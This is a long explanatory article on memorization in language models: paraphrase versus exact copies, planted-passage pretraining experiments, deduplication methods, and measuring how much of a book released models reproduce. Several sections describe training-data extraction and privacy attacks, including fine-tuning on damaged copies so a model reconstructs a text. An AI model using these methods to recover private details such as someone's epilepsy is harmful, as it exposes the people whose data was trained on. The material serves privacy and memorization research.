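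The scoring is generous because an answer counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the generated text. In one test, Wu and colleagues gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model a person's name followed by small talk about the weather or weekend plans. The model produced the memorized answer 26 per cent of the time, so it had not fully learned when the fact was relevant.

The meaningless token was essential. When the model memorized pairs of names without it, the second phase did not help with new wordings. When an ordinary sentence took the token's place, training on a second wording damaged recall with the first, and accuracy on other new wordings fell. The token's role helps reconcile this result with the biography experiments. In a fixed biography, an employer's name follows many other details, and the model can come to depend on them. In Wu and colleagues' strings, only a relation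 marker separates the two names, so the model has no other details to depend on. Their models had also been trained on a great deal of ordinary text beforehand and had learned what mothers and authors were.

Memorized facts can also take on unintended meanings. Wu and colleagues had a model memorize 100 statements that one person was another's mother. For 50 of the pairs, they then fine-tuned it on a false claim that the mother was abusing her child. The model extended the claim to the other 50 pairs, while still correctly answering the original question about who the mother was.

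### Which facts need variety

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether varied text about some people helps a model answer questions about others. They added a second group of 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, while the original group kept one each. When the model was fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities, its accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. With more natural biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent. When they replaced the celebrities with text from Wikipedia and books, the model's English improved but it still could not answer the questions. The benefit seems to depend on varied examples of the same kind of text.

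Together with Wu and colleagues' result, this suggests that a developer doesn't have to paraphrase every fact. If a corpus describes many organ repairers in several ways, a model may be able to answer questions about Marrenby from a single biography of her. The same effect makes privacy harder to protect, because leaving her page unparaphrased would not necessarily stop the model from revealing her epilepsy in answer to a simple question.

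Berglund and colleagues added facts stated in both orders to the training data, but this did not help the model reverse facts it had seen in only one order. Wu and colleagues did a little better. They fine-tuned a model on reversed versions of 50 memorized facts about mothers, which raised its accuracy on reversed versions of the other 50 from 0 to 26 per cent. A developer who wants a model to answer "Who admitted that her own valve had ruined a parish organ?" should include at least one sentence in the training data that describes the admission before it names Marrenby.

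### Scale and repetition

The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained from scratch in these tests had at most 682 million parameters and, except in the test with Wikipedia and books, were trained only on biographies and questions. The larger models in the other experiments had already finished pretraining, and such models may learn a new fact differently from models that see it during pretraining. The biography templates also make it unusually easy to tell a fact from its wording, because the same sentence patterns recur across 100,000 people while the names and dates change.

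The biggest difference between these experiments and real training is repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li's models were trained on text about each person hundreds of times, whereas the Olmo 3 recipe repeats even its highest-rated web text at most seven times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that in a pretraining run of a trillion tokens, their fiction might make up 0.0005 per cent of the data instead of 5 per cent. They leave open whether it would still have a measurable effect, or whether each event would need many more documents or passes.

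## Passages planted in full pretraining runs

Researchers can test whether a tiny share of invented text has a measurable effect in full pretraining by planting texts in a corpus and training a model on it from scratch. They randomly choose how many copies of each text to insert, and the run is otherwise normal.

Choosing at random how often each passage appears lets researchers isolate the effect of repetition. A well-known prayer appears on thousands of web pages, but it may also be short and rhythmic, and either could explain why a model can recite it. If researchers randomly assign some passages 256 copies and others none, the two groups should be alike on average in every other way, so a consistent difference in how well the model memorizes them comes from the copies. To test the effect of wording, researchers can train one model on exact copies and another on the same number of paraphrases.

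### The Hubble models

Wei and colleagues used this design for Hubble, a set of open models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each of the four combinations, they trained a standard model on the web text alone and a perturbed model on the same text with planted passages added.

| Risk | Planted texts | Main tests |
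|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Passages of 1,000 characters from popular and obscure books and from recent Wikipedia articles; one sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases | Loss on the passage; continuing it word for word; preferring the planted sentence to its paraphrase |
| Privacy | Biographies of invented people; openings of European Court of Human Rights cases; chats between people playing assigned characters | Supplying a missing personal detail; matching a username to a character |
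| Leaked test questions | Questions and answers from seven benchmarks | Accuracy on planted and unplanted questions |

Wei and colleagues planted most texts 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, inserting each copy between two web documents with the usual markers around it. To keep the counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the longer planted texts, and they dropped short texts that already appeared in the corpus. The copies came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger one. The models trained with these copies did about as well as the standard ones on general benchmarks.

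Planting so many kinds of text at once could distort the results if, for example, repeated test questions changed how a model learned biographies. Wei and colleagues checked for this by training three smaller models, each with the texts for only one of the three risks. On those texts, each behaved like the model trained with all three sets.

The texts with no copies serve as a control, but the control failed for ELLie, a benchmark about sentences with missing words. Many of its questions share an opening sentence, so a question with no copies could have a near-duplicate with 16 copies. The perturbed models answered more than half of the supposedly unseen questions correctly, while the standard models answered almost none. Wei and colleagues concluded that they couldn't use ELLie to study repetition.

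### Repetition and dilution

A model that has learned something from a planted text should have a lower loss on it than on a similar text it never saw. For the models trained on 500 billion tokens, the table shows the percentage of randomly chosen pairs in which the planted text had the lower loss (chance is 50%).

| Copies | Obscure books, 1B model | Obscure books, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
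|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 54 | 51 | 54 |
| 4 | 50 | 56 | 56 | 65 |
| 16 | 55 | 73 | 70 | 90 |
| 64 | 73 | 99.6 | 93 | 100 |
| 256 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A single copy had almost no effect by this measure. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models throughout their training, cites Hubble among the evidence that verbatim memorization takes substantial repetition. It adds that when a model seems to have memorized text after one exposure, the model is often reconstructing templated text or a frequent pattern.

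The exact wording of a passage can influence a model at fewer copies than it takes for an extraction test to show an effect. With four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a detectably lower loss on it, but an extraction test with a 50-token opening showed a difference only at 16 copies. Four copies were also enough for models to start preferring a planted sentence to its paraphrase.

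Wei and colleagues planted the same texts, in the same numbers, in a smaller and a larger corpus. Their main finding is that memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the larger corpus, on nearly every test. They call this dilution and recommend that developers train on more text overall, in addition to deduplicating, to reduce the risk from sensitive texts.

Dilution works only if the additional text doesn't bring more copies with it. A larger web crawl may find another forty sites with Odile Marrenby's biography, leaving its share of the corpus unchanged. Even the more diluted models, shown in the table, had clearly absorbed the planted texts by 256 copies. Developers who use a larger corpus also often train a larger model on it, which memorizes from fewer copies.

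Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found a similar effect of repetition when they combined ten planted-text experiments in a single training run of 210 billion tokens. Including benchmark questions with their answers four times raised their 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by about one percentage point, while including them 144 times raised it by 19 points.

### Early and late exposure

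Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens to test how the timing of the planted copies matters. Two models received all the copies in one half of training, and four received them all in a single quarter.

When the copies came only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them. In saved versions of the models, memorization rises as the copies arrive, peaks, and then fades, even for texts with 256 copies. The final model memorized more when the copies came only in the last quarter than when they came throughout the run. Bordt and Pawelczyk found a similar pattern when they added random noise, as a kind of watermark, to the numbers that represent some of the training text. Watermarks from late in training were easier to detect.

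Wei and colleagues therefore recommend putting sensitive text early in training. They describe their tests as lower bounds, so a better attack might still recover some text from the first quarter of training. Useful facts fade too, since the tests included trivia answers and biographical details as well as book passages. A developer who wants a model to remember a text has reason to put it late in training or keep repeating it.

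### What happens between exposures

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, had already measured this kind of forgetting step by step and compared exact copies with paraphrases. They resumed training OLMo, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models, from saved checkpoints and added 120 invented passages on subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart. Another forty appeared ten times in different wording each time, with the paraphrases written by GPT-4. The last forty appeared once.

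At every step, Chang and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the final words of three kinds of sentence: one copied from the passage, one reworded, and one that required combining information from several places in it. Each exposure raised these probabilities within a few dozen steps, and then the gain shrank. If R is the share of the gain that remains, the change between steps t₁ and t₂ was roughly

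ΔR = −a × log(t₂/t₁),

where a larger a means faster forgetting. Under this formula, forgetting is fast at first and then slows.

Repeated exposures to a fact add up only if each one comes before the gain from the last has disappeared. Chang and colleagues propose that each fact has a maximum gap between exposures, beyond which the model never learns it, however long training lasts. This could explain Hubble's results, since a larger corpus lengthens the gaps, and text confined to the first quarter of training has no later exposures.

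Exact copies gave a larger immediate gain than paraphrases on all three kinds of sentence, even the reworded ones. But the model also tended to forget the copies faster, and after 2,000 steps the two groups had reached similar levels. In the 7-billion-parameter model resumed after 500 billion tokens, the forgetting rate a was 0.25 for copies and 0.23 for paraphrases on reworded sentences, and 0.20 and 0.15 on sentences that combined information. Paraphrases lost this advantage at the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, where the rates were equal on reworded sentences (0.21) and the model forgot the paraphrased passages faster on the combined ones.

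These differences are small and come from only forty passages per group. Chang and colleagues also measured probabilities and did not check whether the model could produce the right answer. Their test sentences usually contained several other details from the passage, so the results don't show what the model could recall from a name alone.

### The same biography in 256 wordings

Wei and colleagues tested recall from a name by training two more models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. They planted the same texts as before but replaced every biography, and every question from one of the benchmarks, with paraphrases. For example, they replaced 256 identical copies of a biography with 256 different versions written by GPT-4.1 mini. A program rejected any version that left out one of the person's details.

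The original biographies follow a template. One begins "Dora Sloan is from the United States. Dora was born in Phoenix, Arizona", then gives her university, birth date, email address, occupation and an identification number. In the easiest test, the prompt contained all but one detail of the biography, and the model had to pick the missing detail from ten candidates (fifteen for email addresses). In the hardest, the prompt gave only the name, as in "Dora Sloan is an alumni of".

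When Wei and colleagues prompted the 8-billion-parameter models with the rest of the biography, the model trained on exact copies gave details with 100 per cent accuracy, and the one trained on paraphrases with 89 per cent. When the prompt contained only the name, the model trained on paraphrases gave the right detail more often at high repetition counts. Wei and colleagues plot this difference but don't state its size.

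The reversal is more striking because the prompts follow the original template. The model trained on copies had seen almost the same phrases up to 256 times, while the model trained on paraphrases had seen each fact in many different phrasings. The unfamiliar wording may explain part of the drop from 100 to 89 per cent, but it can't explain why the model trained on paraphrases did better with the name alone.

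Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments in tiny models suggest a more likely explanation, which is that a model trained on text that never varies learns to rely on whatever comes before a fact. Hubble's models trained on exact copies show signs of this. When the prompt gave only the name and nationality, accuracy fell for details that came later in the biography, except for email addresses and identification numbers. The models could write out an identification number when given all the text before it, but not when given only the name.

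The results depended on model size and the type of test. Wei and colleagues could not recover the details from the smaller model trained on paraphrases when it had to write the answer instead of choosing from a list. Some correct answers may have been guesses, since even the standard models could sometimes give a person's nationality from the name.

### Better recall and weaker privacy

The result with the name alone is encouraging for developers who want a model to know things. People who ask where Marrenby repaired organs usually give only her name, and varied wording in training appears to help a sufficiently large model answer them.

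Her epilepsy becomes easier to find for the same reason. The paraphrases helped someone who has only her name, and that person has much more to learn about her than someone who can already supply the whole biography except its last sentence.

Wei and colleagues' program kept only paraphrases that contained every detail, which made the exposure as complete as possible. A developer could reverse the check and reject any version that mentions epilepsy, but the remaining versions might still contain clues. Hubble's training data included planted chats between people speaking in character, but not the descriptions of those characters. Given a description and ten usernames, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right username 34 per cent of the time for chats with 64 copies, against 10 per cent by chance. A paraphrase that mentions Marrenby's seizures without using the word "epilepsy" would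 be much easier to decode.

The comparison holds the number of exposures constant, so it roughly matches the case of a developer who replaces forty pasted copies with forty paraphrases. A developer who starts with a single page and adds forty paraphrases also increases the number of times the model is trained on the facts, which could matter more than the change in wording. The paraphrase runs also do not show how much rewording reduces verbatim copying, because Wei and colleagues tested those models on personal details and benchmark questions, not on reciting whole biographies.

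### Paraphrased exam questions

The paraphrased benchmark was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Wei and colleagues planted reworded questions with their answers and then tested the models on the original wording. Both models did no better than chance, even though varied wording had made biographical details easier to retrieve.

Wei and colleagues suggest that a few leaked questions aren't enough to teach a model the task. MMLU's format may also be part of the reason, because the answer is the letter of the right option and a model that has learned the underlying fact must still match it to the list. In a general evaluation, the 8-billion-parameter standard model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 28.0 per cent on MMLU, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while the one trained on 500 billion scored 53.9 per cent. The paraphrase models were trained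 on the smaller corpus, so they may have been unable to use the format even when they knew the fact.

Another benchmark, WinoGrande, shows how closely learning can depend on format. Its questions ask which of two people or things fits a blank in a sentence. Wei and colleagues planted some of these questions in multiple-choice form, then tested the models by having them compare two completed sentences. More planted copies sometimes made the models less accurate. For MMLU, repeating the paraphrase runs on 500 billion tokens would help distinguish a failure to learn the facts from a failure to handle the format.

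### Templates, rewriting models and scale

The exact-copy biographies all follow one template, which may exaggerate the contrast with paraphrases. Real pages about a person vary, and copies of a real page often appear among other pages that mention the same facts. GPT-4.1 mini wrote almost all the paraphrases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrote the MMLU questions that GPT-4.1 mini's safety filter blocked. A rewriting model that changed less of the wording, or always kept the details in the same order, might not give the same benefit.

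The compute needed for full pretraining limits how many alternatives researchers can try. Training one 8-billion-parameter Hubble model on 100 billion tokens took about 7,620 A100 GPU hours, and Wei and colleagues trained only one paraphrase model of each size. Bordt and Pawelczyk reduce the compute needed by combining experiments. They also propose using short continued-training runs to check for interference between experiments before pretraining, and they found very little among their ten.

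One of those experiments tested how often a model must see an invented fact to learn it. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to each fact and changed how often related text would appear in the next stretch of training. By the end, the model answered only 25 per cent of questions about the facts correctly, but this approach could still help developers who want to include enough paraphrases for a model to learn a fact.

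The corpora are also small by commercial standards. Hubble's largest had 500 billion tokens, against 15 trillion for Llama 3, and Beam's training was about 238 times as long as the paraphrase runs. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), which repeats passages up to 128 times while training models to fill gaps in text, also acknowledges that a team training its own models from scratch can't study the largest ones. Hubble's counts therefore can't be applied directly to a commercial run. A larger corpus would dilute 256 paraphrases much further, but a larger model would learn more from each one, and no run so far has compared copies with paraphrases using both a larger corpus and a larger model.

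## Models retrained on deduplicated data

Wei and colleagues added repeated passages to a corpus and measured how much more their models memorized. The web is already full of repeats, and most developers want fewer. The most direct way to measure the effect of deduplication is to train one model on the original corpus and another on a deduplicated version, then compare how much each copies. In the best-known comparison, deduplication cut copying by a factor of ten or more. Later experiments showed that a model can still complete a passage after researchers have deleted every exact copy of it from the training data.

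### Exact repeats

Comparing every passage in a corpus with every other passage would take far too long. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, avoid this with a suffix array. A program joins all the documents into one long string and considers every suffix, meaning the text from some position to the end. It then sorts the suffixes alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted list is

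a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana,

which the program stores as the starting positions 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. The letters "ana" occur twice in the word, so two suffixes begin with them, and sorting puts those two side by side. In a corpus, repeated passages end up next to each other in the same way, and one pass through the list finds them all.

Lee and colleagues count a shared run of at least 50 tokens as a duplicate. They cut it from one of the documents and leave the rest of that document in place. Odile Marrenby's 43-word biography is close to that minimum. If a genealogy site changed "faulty" to "broken" in the middle, the text on either side would be too short to match.

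### Near-duplicates

To catch such cases, developers compare documents by the short word sequences they contain. Take "She has had epilepsy since childhood" and "She has had epilepsy since infancy". Each contains four three-word sequences. They share three ("She has had", "has had epilepsy" and "had epilepsy since"), and there are five different sequences in total. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of shared sequences divided by the total:

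J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 3/5 = 0.6.

The position of a change affects J. If the second sentence were "She has had asthma since childhood", only "She has had" would match, and J would be 1/7, or about 0.14.

MinHash is a fast way to estimate J, the fraction of two documents' distinct word sequences that appear in both. A hash function assigns each sequence an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the lowest number in each document. Every sequence in the two documents combined is equally likely to have the lowest number overall. The documents' lowest numbers match exactly when both documents contain that sequence, so they match with probability J. The program repeats this with many hash functions to give each document a list of numbers, called its signature. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates J.

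Even signatures are slow to compare in pairs across a whole corpus. Lee and colleagues used five-word sequences and signatures of 9,000 numbers, divided into 450 groups of 20. Two documents became candidates only if all 20 numbers matched in at least one group, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

They then removed candidates that a direct comparison also found to be similar enough.

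Under the formula, a modest drop in J can sharply reduce the chance that two texts become candidates. Marrenby's biography contains 39 five-word sequences. Changing "Hobart" to "Launceston" alters five of them, so the two versions share 34 of 44 and J is 0.77. Their chance of becoming candidates is then about 93 per cent. If the site also changes "valve" to "pipe", J falls to 29/49, or 0.59, and the chance drops to about 1 per cent. Two changed words would barely affect J for a page of a thousand words, so deduplication is most likely to miss short texts.

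The grouping step also misses some near-duplicates. In *FOLD*, Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026) looked for near-duplicates in a sample of 3 million web pages by comparing every pair of signatures, which took five days. A standard pipeline took two hours and found 92 per cent of the same near-duplicates.

### The effect on copying

Lee and colleagues tested both methods on C4, a web collection whose makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. C4 still contained one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times. MinHash identified 3 per cent of the documents as near-duplicates, and the suffix array showed that 7 per cent of the tokens were in repeated strings.

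The experiment compared three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data.

| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
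| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one pass through the data, the two models trained on deduplicated data copied less than the original model by a factor of 10 to 14. They generally predicted new text as well as the original model or better, but the original model did better on text that had duplicates in the training set, because it had memorized that text. Both deduplicated models copied more after a second pass.

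When Lee and colleagues prompted the deduplicated models with the first 32 tokens of a training document, the models still reproduced the continuation more often for documents that had duplicates before deduplication than for those that had none. Lee and colleagues suggest that stricter deduplication may be needed.

*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) compared how often 100-character strings appeared in the training data with how often models generated them. Models generated a string that appeared ten times about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Cutting ten copies of a string to one can therefore reduce how often models generate it by far more than a factor of ten, which helps explain why removing duplicates has such a large effect.

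They also generated a million samples from two of Lee and colleagues' models, the original and the one trained without repeated strings. The deduplicated model reproduced about one-twentieth as much training text, measured in strings of 400 characters. This is a second measurement of the same two models, so it doesn't show that deduplicating another corpus would have the same effect.

Kandpal and colleagues studied a privacy attack in which someone generates a lot of text from a model and then tries to identify which parts came from the training data. They tested three ways of scoring the text, all of which did little better than chance on strings that had appeared only once in training. Deduplication considerably weakened two of them, but the third, which compares the model's predictions with those of another model, worked almost as well as before. After deduplication, an attacker would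 have far fewer copied strings to find but could still recognise many of them.

Both studies mostly looked at what models produce without a prompt. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, instead gave models the openings of training passages. They tested the GPT-Neo family, which has 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and checked whether each model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Three things made this more likely:

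- **Repetition.** Models seldom completed passages with only a few copies, but the rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies.
- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters added about 19 percentage points.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33 per cent of passages after a 50-token opening and 65 per cent after 450 tokens.

The sample deliberately included many heavily repeated passages, so these percentages don't apply to the training set as a whole. Carlini and colleagues also gave the same openings to GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus, to check that the models weren't just predicting easy text. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

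Carlini and colleagues concluded that deduplication would not completely prevent leakage, since models sometimes reproduced even passages with few copies. They also found that larger models memorize more and that longer prompts extract more of what was memorized. A corpus that is safe enough for one model can therefore be unsafe for a larger one. A developer who deduplicates a corpus and then trains a model ten times larger on it may lose part of the benefit, and tests with short prompts may miss this.

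### How near-duplicates reinforce one another

A deduplicated corpus can still contain thousands of slightly different versions of a passage. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measures how much these versions add to a model's memory of the original.

They used a language model to write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and randomly chose half to plant. For each planted passage, they inserted the original and nine altered versions at random places in a public-domain book. They then continued pretraining a small finished model on these books and used its predictions to judge which of the 200 passages it had seen. The more accurately they could judge this, the more strongly the model had memorized the originals. In other runs, they planted exact copies instead, to calculate how many would have the same effect as the altered versions.

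The table gives the results for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters. A value of 1 means an altered version contributes as much as an exact copy, and 0 means it contributes nothing.

| Change to the 100-token passage | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 15 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.52 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
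| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 20 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

A copy's effect falls gradually as more of its tokens are replaced, so developers have no natural threshold beyond which they could ignore altered copies. Two copies with ten tokens replaced in each have more effect than one exact copy. Yet ten replacements scattered through 100 tokens almost never leave 50 unchanged tokens in a row, so the standard search for repeated strings would miss nearly all such copies. The other three models that Shilov and colleagues tested behaved similarly.

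Shared wording contributed much more to memorization than shared meaning did. With ten tokens replaced, plausible substitutes reinforced memorization of the original only slightly more than random ones, which often turned the sentence into nonsense. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared an average of 29 four-token sequences with the original, against about 8 for Llama 3's, and reinforced its wording more than twice as much. A developer who paraphrases to prevent copying should therefore check how much of the original wording the rewriting model has kept.

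Shilov and colleagues chose training settings that produced clear memorization, and they trained on only 8.8 million tokens of books. Their values therefore measure how altered versions compare with exact copies and don't indicate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage after ordinary pretraining. When they also tested extraction, near-duplicates made a similar relative contribution.

Shilov and colleagues also searched SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose makers had removed almost half of the original data as near-duplicate documents. They picked 100 passages that still appeared about 1,000 times each, and estimated that each also had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing every 50-token string that matched one of these passages would still leave an average of 2,500 near-duplicates per passage within 20 edits. Such heavily repeated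 passages aren't typical, and many are harmless, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow the same template.

### Passages that models complete after their removal

Deduplication always leaves one copy of a repeated text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger measure by deleting every copy and retraining the model.

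Researchers trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every training document and found 151,598 cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. They then removed every exact occurrence of these 50-token passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of the removed passages.

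Stricter filters reduced this number. In the strictest version, Liu and colleagues removed any 50-token stretch of the corpus that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a memorized passage, so a common phrase such as "at the end of the" could trigger a deletion. About 1 per cent of the passages, roughly 1,500, still survived.

Some of these completions are trivial. If a passage counts upwards in Roman numerals, for example, a model can continue it without having seen it. Liu and colleagues used three checks to estimate how many completions were trivial. They gave the same openings to GPT-2 and to a model trained on other parts of the same web collection, and they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether each passage followed a simple pattern. All three checks indicated that simple patterns made up a larger share of the remaining completions as the filters became stricter.

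Other survivors were distinctive texts, such as famous quotations, which a model could hardly produce by following a pattern. Liu and colleagues searched the original corpus for near-duplicates of a random selection of survivors and found some for every passage they checked. The filter had missed these versions because of small differences. They found no case of a model recreating a distinctive passage without a near-duplicate or an obvious pattern to work from. The 40 per cent figure therefore mostly measures how much an exact-match filter leaves behind.

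Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-match version as one of their ten experiments. They took 1,000 passages that an existing model had memorized, replaced the training sequences that contained them, and trained their model from scratch. The new model still completed 74.4 per cent of the passages. Many of the memorized texts were software licences and standard website text, which exist in many slightly different versions. This may be why the figure is so much higher than Liu and colleagues'. The replication confirms that a model can complete passages whose exact copies were removed from its training data, but it doesn't establish how often this typically happens.

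Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this weakness. They took texts of about 250 tokens, too recent to have been in the models' training data, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each by replacing tokens at random positions. After fine-tuning on versions with about half the tokens replaced, even a model with 500 million parameters could complete a text word for word. The damage fell in different places each time, so the versions together still contained the whole text. Most models failed when each version contained only a 25-token piece of the text surrounded by random tokens.

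Deduplication therefore reduces copying overall but does not reliably prevent a model from copying any particular passage. It works best on distinctive text whose copies are identical or nearly so, and worst on text that people quote, adapt and reformat, because each altered version can escape the filter and still reinforce the original. A developer who needs to protect a specific passage has to search for its variants and then test the trained model with long prompts.

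### When repetition wastes training and when it helps

Repeated text also affects how well a model learns from everything else. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on mixtures in which 90 per cent of the tokens came from documents that appeared once and 10 per cent came from a smaller pool of repeated documents. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the pool's size, so that a model might train on a large pool ten times or a tiny one 1,000 times.

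Repetition did the most damage when a pool of intermediate size was repeated an intermediate number of times. The largest model was harmed most by about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens, and the smallest by about 1,400 repeats of some 50,000 tokens. Chudnovsky and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between fitting the repeated text and learning what applies more widely. A large pool repeated a few times is still fairly varied, and a tiny pool leaves little to memorize, but memorizing a pool of intermediate size can take up a substantial part of the model's capacity. They found the same peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so it isn't specific to language models.

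At its worst, repetition raised the loss on new text by between 1 and 4 per cent. Even a small reduction in loss takes a great deal of computation, and the largest model did only as well as a model trained without repeats using 67 per cent of the computation. That figure comes from a curve relating loss to computation that was fitted to just six runs, so it is less certain than the existence of the peak in loss.

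Larger models reached the point of greatest damage after fewer repeats. If the fitted trend continued, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it after about eight repeats. That model is 20 times larger than any Chudnovsky and colleagues tested, and they warn that the formula eventually breaks down for very large models.

Repeating a whole corpus a few times appears to do less harm. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to about four passes over the same text worked almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that models continue to learn from repeated tokens, but that repetition also does harm that grows faster than the number of repeats. This harm is greater for models that are large relative to the amount of unique text.

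These experiments mostly compare repeated text with new text of the same quality. A developer who has run out of good text must instead choose between repeating it and adding worse text. Repeating the highest-rated pages, as was done for Olmo 3, makes sense if the alternative is low-quality text, but it can also increase copying. In one of Kandpal and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the number of times a model regenerated its training text.

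Repetition can be more useful after pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating a set of long worked solutions improved a model's results and helped it learn faster, contrary to the usual advice for pretraining. The aim there is to teach a way of reasoning from a small set of examples.

Deduplication also has drawbacks. Lee and colleagues point out that credits and attributions often appear on many pages, so a program that removes repeated strings might delete an author's name but keep the text. Shilov and colleagues add that cutting passages from documents can make what remains incoherent, and that a threshold low enough to catch most near-duplicates would also remove valuable text. Some repeated text, such as a well-known quotation, is also worth memorizing.

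### Facts in many wordings

A search for duplicates compares strings, so it rarely finds a fact restated in different words. The paraphrase of Marrenby's biography in the first section shares only two five-word sequences with the original, out of 81 across both texts. Their Jaccard similarity is about 0.02, so MinHash would treat them as unrelated even though both report her work in Hobart and her epilepsy.

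Deduplication has the least effect on facts that are stated in many different wordings, and these are the facts a model is most likely to be able to use. If forty genealogy sites paste in the same biography, deduplication leaves one copy, and the model has far less chance to learn the facts. But if each site writes its own account, all forty remain, and such varied wording helped Hubble's larger model recall details from a name alone.

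None of the extraction tests in these studies would detect this, because they don't measure factual recall. A hospital that wants to keep Marrenby's epilepsy private would have to find every mention of it, even in documents that share no sentences.

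## What can be recovered from released models

Retraining a model to test deduplication is affordable only on a small scale. To learn what happens at full scale, researchers test models that companies have already released. These are the systems people use, but outsiders can't change the training data and usually can't see it. If a model reproduces a novel, researchers can't tell whether the web held thousands of copies, whether the developer trained on the book several times, or whether the novel's prose is easy to learn.

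Developers' own statements about their training data help a little. Reflection AI started Beam's web collection with 245 billion pages and kept 97 billion after deleting exact copies. It processed the non-English pages separately. From the rest, a search for near-duplicates removed another 53 per cent of the tokens, and the company accepted that this would include some pages that weren't duplicates. It later trained on its code 2.3 times on average, and on its scientific and technical text 2.1 times. Because a developer can repeat parts of a collection after deduplicating it, the label "deduplicated" doesn't tell an outsider how many times the model was trained on a given page.

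### Measuring how much of a book a model has memorized

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that Meta included in the training data for its Llama models. They picked 100 of these at random. The other 100 included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

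They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

where each factor is the probability of the correct token, given everything before it. This is the one-attempt probability that Hayes and colleagues proposed measuring, and anyone with the parameters can compute it without generating any text. The product shrinks quickly. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 90 per cent has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing all 50. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 per cent, or about one success in 1,000 attempts.

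They repeated the calculation every ten characters through each book, or about 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation.

To check that the threshold didn't pick up lucky guesses, they ran the same test on text the models could not have memorized. In a 2025 novel, which postdates Llama 3.1's training data, no continuation had a probability of even 10⁻¹³ per cent, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tested a Books3 title on Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 could continue only widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible.

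### Differences between books and between models

Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters passed the test only about 0.6 per cent of the time on randomly chosen passages from Books3, but the rate varied enormously between books. The table shows coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, at three stricter thresholds.

| Model | Book | p of at least 1% | p of at least 10% | p of at least 50% |
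|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
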